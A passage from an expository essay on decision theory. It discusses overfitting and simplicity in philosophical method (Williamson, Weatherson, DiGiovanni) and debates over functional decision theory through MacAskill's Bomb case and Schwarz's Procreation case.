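|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best flat line | 1 | 10.8 | −22.6 | −541 |
| Best straight line | 2 | 0.8 | −3.6 | −42 |
| Curve through every point | 5 | 0 | −5 | −5 |

How far she should favour simplicity depends on how unreliable her data are. She should choose the straight line if her readings are typically off by half a unit, but take the bump at x = 2 seriously if they are typically off by only a tenth. The flat line is the simplest of the three, and it does worst in both cases.

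Forster and Sober also noticed that a researcher could cheat by looking at the readings first and then proposing the exact curve above as a hypothesis with no adjustable numbers. Its score would be 0, which beats the straight line. *Simplicity and the Sub-Family Problem for Model Selection* (2022) replies that researchers should balance fit against simplicity only among models they had some reason to consider before looking at the current data.

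### Philosophers who fit every verdict

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom* (2023), a draft chapter of his book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* (2024), Timothy Williamson argues that philosophers overfit too, and that few of them have learned to worry about it. His main example is the search for a definition of knowledge. A philosopher proposes a short definition, someone describes a case that seems to refute it, the philosopher adds a clause, and someone finds a counterexample to the longer version. Williamson compares this to ancient astronomers, who added another small circle to a planet's orbit whenever the planet was not where they had predicted.

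He calls such a method "error-fragile", because a single mistaken verdict can permanently rule out a true theory. Even if each verdict is probably right, a large collection of them probably includes a mistake. For example, if 50 verdicts each have an independent 98% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is only about 36%. A theory that fits all 50 therefore probably fits at least one mistaken verdict.

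Williamson doubts that greater care would help much, because he traces many mistaken verdicts to heuristics, which people use without noticing to answer questions quickly and mostly reliably. He describes several in *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*. Two may bear on decision theory, though he does not make that connection in the paper.

People sometimes ignore small differences. This may be why each of the devil's trades looks so attractive, since each lowers the probability of winning only slightly. If so, we should distrust our verdicts on the separate trades rather than our verdict on the last ticket.

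The other heuristic is to judge a conditional by supposing that its "if" clause is true and then judging the rest. Someone facing Newcomb's boxes may ask herself, "Will I be rich if I take only one?" She supposes that she takes one, and so expects to find the million. A two-boxer could argue that one-boxing appeals to people because this heuristic leads them to EDT's probabilities, whether or not those are the right ones to use in choosing. Showing that this happens would take psychological experiments.

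Decision theory shows some symptoms of overfitting, since philosophers have added benchmarks and cycle-breaking procedures to CDT and then found counterexamples to the revised theories. Williamson also warns against avoiding refutation in another way, by weakening a theory until it rules out almost nothing, for example by having a decision theory permit every act in a hard case.

Williamson advises philosophers to put "somewhat more weight on simplicity and strength" than they now do, without neglecting verdicts about cases. He is unusually willing to accept the consequences. Greco (2025), in a review of Williamson's *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, calls him "a paradigmatic bullet biter", known for holding, for example, that a single hair separates being bald from not being bald.

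### Letting a theory correct the verdicts

Weatherson (2003), in *What Good are Counterexamples?*, had already argued that a simple theory can survive a clear counterexample. He defends the old definition of knowledge as justified true belief. Suppose someone reads the time from a clock that stopped exactly twelve hours ago. Her belief is true and justified, but most people say she doesn't know the time. Since Edmund Gettier published cases of this kind in 1963, most philosophers have taken them to refute the definition.

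Weatherson grants that such cases count against the old definition. But he also asks whether a definition is simple, has acceptable consequences for the rest of our theories, and picks out something theoretically important. The old definition does well on these other tests, and he thinks this might be enough to make it correct, though he does not say that it probably is. A strong verdict counts more against a theory than a weak one, and many people think that a verdict about an ordinary case counts more than one about a fantastic case. A verdict also counts less if we can explain why it seemed right despite being mistaken.

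One of his examples is prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky intended only as a description of how people choose. It matches our verdicts about more cases than expected utility theory does, but it would still be a bad standard for good choices, because its recommendations depend on which outcome one treats as neutral. Suppose someone receives $1,000 and must then choose between another $500 and a coin flip for another $1,000 or nothing. Alternatively, suppose she receives $2,000 and must then choose between giving back $500 and a coin flip that decides whether she gives back $1,000 or nothing. In both versions she chooses between $1,500 for certain and an even chance of $1,000 or $2,000. Prospect theory typically favours the safe option in the first version and the gamble in the second. Few people would accept that as good advice, however well it matches what they would do.

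Weatherson supports his general claim with a theory of meaning that he takes from Lewis. On this theory, a word refers to the property that best combines fit with our use of the word and naturalness, which roughly means being simple and important. We can be wrong about a whole class of cases because natural properties are scarce, and the nearest one may not match our usage exactly. Even if this is right about "know", it helps less with "rational". EDT and CDT are both simple and agree with most ordinary verdicts, so a preference for natural properties may count against the more complicated theories derived from them without favouring either EDT or CDT over the other.

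Williamson shares Weatherson's respect for simplicity but rejects his example. He thinks "justified true belief" is a case of overfitting, because it joins conditions that have little to do with each other. He also sets a demanding standard for anyone who blames a heuristic for the usual verdict about Gettier's cases. They must identify the heuristic, find independent evidence that people use it, and show that it produces this verdict. They must also explain why "know" should refer to justified true belief when people don't use the word that way. Savage did something like identifying the heuristic when he reversed his Allais choice, since his ticket table suggests what might have misled him.

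### Where the comparison with science fails

The researcher can settle her question by taking a reading at x = 6. If she gets something close to 6, nobody will defend the curve that predicted 51. A decision theorist can also try a theory on a new case, but she learns only whether people accept the theory's advice. If their verdicts are unreliable, a theory that predicts them well will have the same faults.

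Weatherson discusses a similar worry from the philosopher Robert Cummins, that we cannot check intuitions the way people could check Galileo's telescope, by pointing it at distant mountains on Earth and then walking over to look at them. Ernest Sosa replied that we cannot check perception as a whole either. Weatherson answers that we can at least compare sight with touch, whereas it is hard to divide intuitions into kinds that could check each other. When we overruled the old verdict that whales are fish, we had learned a good deal about what most fish have in common. Nobody has a comparable stock of facts about rational choices that doesn't already depend on verdicts or principles.

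Simplicity also protects the researcher only against scattered errors. If the true line is y = x and her instrument adds 1 to every reading of y, the line y = x + 1 will fit her data perfectly and be wrong everywhere. Heuristics that everyone shares could produce errors of this kind. Williamson compares such cases to "a repeatable experiment whose design ignores a hidden source of systematic error". He proposes finding out how the heuristics work, which psychologists can study without first deciding what is rational. This is probably the best substitute for independent data, but it can only help us identify verdicts to distrust, and we would still need another way to choose a theory.

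Akaike's formula also needs a value for σ, and nobody knows how often verdicts about choices are wrong. Philosophers divide almost evenly over Newcomb's problem, so if it has a single right answer, about half of them are mistaken. But that tells us little about the error rate for cases on which nearly everyone agrees.

Finally, a theory's simplicity depends on the terms used to state it. Suppose the researcher had recorded a quantity z, defined as y − x(x − 1)(x − 3)(x − 4)/4. Her five values of z would be 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the overfitted curve would be the straight line z = x, and the true law would be the complicated one. Williamson admits that counting adjustable numbers is only a rule of thumb. A wave with three adjustable numbers can fit almost any readings if its peaks are close enough together. A cubic curve needs four, yet scientists would usually think it a better explanation.

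Which decision theory is simplest also depends on which terms are treated as basic. If "dependency hypothesis" is a basic term, Lewis's formula for CDT is slightly shorter than the formula for EDT, because P(Kᵢ) is shorter than P(Sᵢ | A). If we have to spell out what depends causally on what, EDT is much simpler. FDT's formula is short only if we can use "subjunctive dependence" without explaining it. Requiring natural terms wouldn't resolve this, because causal theorists think causation is the natural notion to use in evaluating acts, and evidential theorists disagree. They would have to settle much of their original dispute before they could agree on which theory is simpler.

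### Whether verdicts are reasons

Williamson and Weatherson treat verdicts as data that are sometimes wrong. In *How to not do decision theory backwards*, DiGiovanni argues that verdicts should not be data at all. The essay begins with a man who has played a new dice game at a casino. The rules were too complicated for him to work out the odds, but it seemed obvious to him that he should play. He concludes that it makes sense to give a higher probability to the outcomes in which he wins. This is backwards, because he was supposed to use his probabilities to decide whether to play.

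DiGiovanni thinks philosophers reason in the same way when they choose a decision theory because it recommends one-boxing or smoking. Saying that someone ought to choose an act means that she has decisive reasons for it, so the verdict isn't a further reason. DiGiovanni also rejects the popular method of adjusting principles and verdicts until they agree, if it gives verdicts any weight of their own. Verdicts are useful only for leading us to reasons, which we must then judge separately.

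For example, many people think one should smoke in the lesion case, apparently because one shouldn't choose an act just to give oneself good news. Many of them also think one should cooperate with an exact twin, because the twin is certain to do the same. But that looks like choosing for the sake of good news. Someone might escape the conflict by deciding, as FDT's supporters suggest, that she is really an algorithm and that her choice settles what every copy does. DiGiovanni says she should accept this only if she has good grounds for thinking she is an algorithm, not just because it lets her cooperate.

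DiGiovanni says much the same about a stranger who asks for $5,000 that would otherwise go to an effective charity. The stranger, who is known to be honest, will roll a die with a trillion sides and turn the universe into a utopia if it lands on seven. Almost everyone would refuse. An upper limit on utility could justify refusing, but only if a utopia really isn't a trillion times as good as saving a life. If someone adopts the limit to avoid paying, her utilities no longer measure how much she values things.

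This is a strong objection to some ways of arguing. FDT's supporters do often list the cases that it gets right and infer that an agent should think of herself as an algorithm. DiGiovanni's method can also settle some questions that seemed to require verdicts. For example, we can reject alphabetical decision theory without looking at its recommendations, because an act's place in the alphabet is no reason to choose it.

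A natural objection is that a strong verdict may reflect a reason we cannot yet state. DiGiovanni accepts this possibility but thinks such verdicts are weak evidence. We often find an obvious reason soon after noticing a verdict, but we have far less practice at finding reasons that take years to put into words, and nobody has recorded how often the verdicts in those cases turned out to be right. Such a record could change DiGiovanni's mind.

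But intuitions about reasons have no track record either, which is a problem for this reply. DiGiovanni answers that they don't need one, because they are not predictions. On this view, someone who says that it would be arbitrary to favour one side of a fair die is expressing what she finds unacceptable. But a person who says that it would be insane to pay the stranger could claim to be doing the same. And when two people find opposite reasons compelling, at least one of them is misjudging how much her reason supports, so we can fairly ask how reliable such judgements are. DiGiovanni shows that a reason explains a choice in a way that a bare verdict cannot, but it doesn't follow that we are better at recognising good reasons than good choices.

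### Whether simplicity is a reason

By DiGiovanni's standard, simplicity is a worse reason than a verdict. The length of a rule is not a fact about the boxes, the predictor or anything the agent wants. Nobody would think they had a reason to take one box because the theory recommending it has fewer clauses. DiGiovanni says explicitly that reasons need not be simple or general, and would let an agent add particular commitments to her theory if her present aims support them.

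Simplicity could still be evidence about which theory is correct, but it would then need a track record, and it has a good one only in fields where people can check predictions. Some of its appeal may also come from our dislike of arbitrary clauses. We would reject the rule "follow CDT, except on Tuesdays" because the day of the week is irrelevant, and a shorter wording wouldn't improve it. By contrast, Gallow treats Paul's button differently from Newcomb's boxes because pressing gives Paul information about which act does more good. A clause based on that difference makes the theory longer, but it isn't arbitrary. When a philosopher adds a clause to CDT, we should ask whether it mentions something that matters to the choice, which doesn't depend on how many clauses the theory has.

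DiGiovanni is equally doubtful about some arguments for axioms. A money pump shows that someone's preferences would lead to a bad pattern of choices across several situations, but it doesn't show what is wrong with preferring one option to another in any one of them. Anyone who accepted this objection would also have to give up the standard argument against Buchak.

### The bomb in the left-hand box

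MacAskill describes a case in which FDT's short rule gives a verdict that he thinks would refute any theory. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a live bomb, and taking it means burning slowly to death. Right is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out which box she would take. The predictor put a bomb in Left if she expected the agent to take Right, and left it empty if she expected the agent to take Left. Her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. She left a note explaining that she expected the agent to take Right and so put the bomb in Left. The agent is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her again.

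CDT and EDT recommend taking Right, while FDT recommends taking Left. To see why, let D be how bad it is to burn to death, measured in dollars, and suppose that the simulated agent also saw a bomb.

1. If the agent's function returns "Left" when she sees a bomb, the predictor almost always leaves Left empty, and the agent takes it for nothing. She burns only if the predictor makes a mistake, so she loses D/10²⁴ on average.
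2. If it returns "Right", the predictor almost always plants the bomb and the agent pays, so she loses almost exactly $100 on average.
3. Left is the better policy if D is less than about $10²⁶.

Among 10²⁴ people who would take Left, we should expect one to burn and the rest to pay nothing. The same number of people who would take Right pay about $10²⁶ between them.

MacAskill objects that the agent in his story can see the bomb and is not choosing a policy for 10²⁴ people. He proposes a principle called Guaranteed Payoffs, on which an agent who is certain of the state of the world and the outcome of each act should choose the act with the highest utility. The agent in the story knows that Left means burning to death and Right means losing $100, so taking Left violates the principle. Some philosophers deny that anyone should be completely certain of such facts. MacAskill replies that a similar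 principle could apply to people who are nearly certain. If burning is as bad as losing $10 million, anyone who evaluates the two boxes as they now stand should prefer Right whenever she thinks the chance of a bomb is above 1 in 100,000.

Guaranteed Payoffs is itself short and general, and it resembles one of DiGiovanni's examples of a compelling reason, that one should prefer an act that would certainly cause better consequences. MacAskill's case against FDT therefore doesn't rest only on the horror of the example. FDT's supporters already reject the principle when they leave the visible $1,000 in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, though rejecting it in Bomb leads to a much worse outcome.

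Demski replies by judging the choice, as he usually does, from the agent's prior. On that prior, the odds are a trillion trillion to one that someone who would take Left does better than someone who would take Right. He compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who accepts a bet at those odds, loses, and then says that it was irrational to bet. If MacAskill had described only a box with a bomb and a box that costs $100, with no predictor, FDT would also recommend Right.

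The comparison with gambling supports only part of Demski's argument. A gambler who has lost can't take back the bet, whereas the agent can still pay $100 and live. Being disposed to take Left was good, but we have to decide whether she should now act on that disposition. Demski answers that if she would back out on seeing a bomb, the predictor would almost certainly have planted one. That is true, and it is why the policy is good. But someone who accepts Guaranteed Payoffs will say that it no longer matters, because the bomb is already there.

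The argument doesn't need such an extreme error rate. This matters because Weatherson's remarks might suggest that the case is too fantastic to be evidence. If D is $10 million and the predictor makes one mistake in a million, the policy of taking Left costs $10 on average instead of $100. People run comparable risks to save money, for example by driving a long way to avoid an air fare. But carrying out the policy when you can see the bomb seems absurd, and it seems just as absurd at an error rate of one in a million. FDT's supporters also can't easily dismiss fantastic cases, since Newcomb's problem is one.

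### What the simulated agent sees

The calculation assumed that the simulated agent saw a bomb. MacAskill doesn't say whether it did, and one commenter points out that the answer depends on this. The table shows the average loss from each policy, assuming that anyone who sees no bomb takes Left and pays nothing.

| What the simulation sees | Take Left on seeing a bomb | Take Right on seeing a bomb |
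|---|---|---|
| A bomb in Left | D/10²⁴ | about $100 |
| No bomb in Left | D/10²⁴ | $100/10²⁴ |

If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it takes Left, whatever the real agent would do on seeing one. The predictor then plants a bomb only by mistake, and the agent gains nothing by being willing to take Left on seeing one. In this version updateless decision theory recommends Right, and FDT does too if it treats the two observations as separate inputs, in which case everyone agrees on Right.

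If the simulation does see a bomb, the agent might be the simulation herself. If she is, taking Left hurts nobody and leads the predictor to leave the real box empty. As in the simulated version of Newcomb's problem, this will not persuade a selfish agent, who will take Right in case she is real. Another commenter objects that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to Left before opening her eyes. The first commenter replies that the agent made no such commitment and that, given her values, it is now rational to take Right.

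One could remove this complication by supposing that the predictor's method doesn't create anyone who could wonder whether she is real. A defender of FDT might answer that any model accurate enough to predict a conscious person would itself be conscious. But the case against FDT doesn't depend on this, because FDT recommends Left even to an agent who knows that she is real and that the predictor's model gave an answer for someone who sees a bomb.

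### When most followers do badly

Nearly everyone with FDT's policy does well in Bomb, but not in Schwarz's Procreation case. An agent is deciding whether to have a child and knows that having one would make her miserable. She has reason to believe that her father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, she would probably not exist. She would rather exist miserably than not at all, so FDT recommends having the child.

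Suppose a happy life is worth 100 to her, a miserable one 10 and never existing 0, and there is a 5% chance that her father did the opposite of what FDT recommended. If FDT recommends having a child, her expected value is 0.95 × 10 = 9.5. If it recommends having none, her expected value is 0.05 × 100 = 5. But she already exists, so CDT recommends having no child, which would give her a happy life.

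One of Schwarz's readers objected that the story is inconsistent, because each generation would exist only if the one before had made the same miserable choice, and so on without end. Schwarz replied that he had never meant the father's choice to be certain, so the story is consistent. He added that he could see no meaningful statistical sense in which followers of FDT do better here. A defender could answer that they are more likely to exist. But that is an advantage only if we count people who were never born as doing worse, and it seems odd for someone to ruin her life to avoid never being born when she knows she already exists.

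Schwarz finds such advice insane, as he does refusing to pay a blackmailer $1 to avoid ruin. But he concedes that this is "not much of an objection", since Yudkowsky and Soares think it irrational to pay, and neither side can prove its judgement from premises that the other accepts. He would test a theory by how well agents who follow it do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. By that test CDT usually beats FDT, because agents who follow CDT never give up available money or safety. FDT's supporters also count the problems that an agent avoids by being the sort of person she is. Schwarz thinks his test is somewhat better, but when a reader pressed him, he admitted that he couldn't prove that either.
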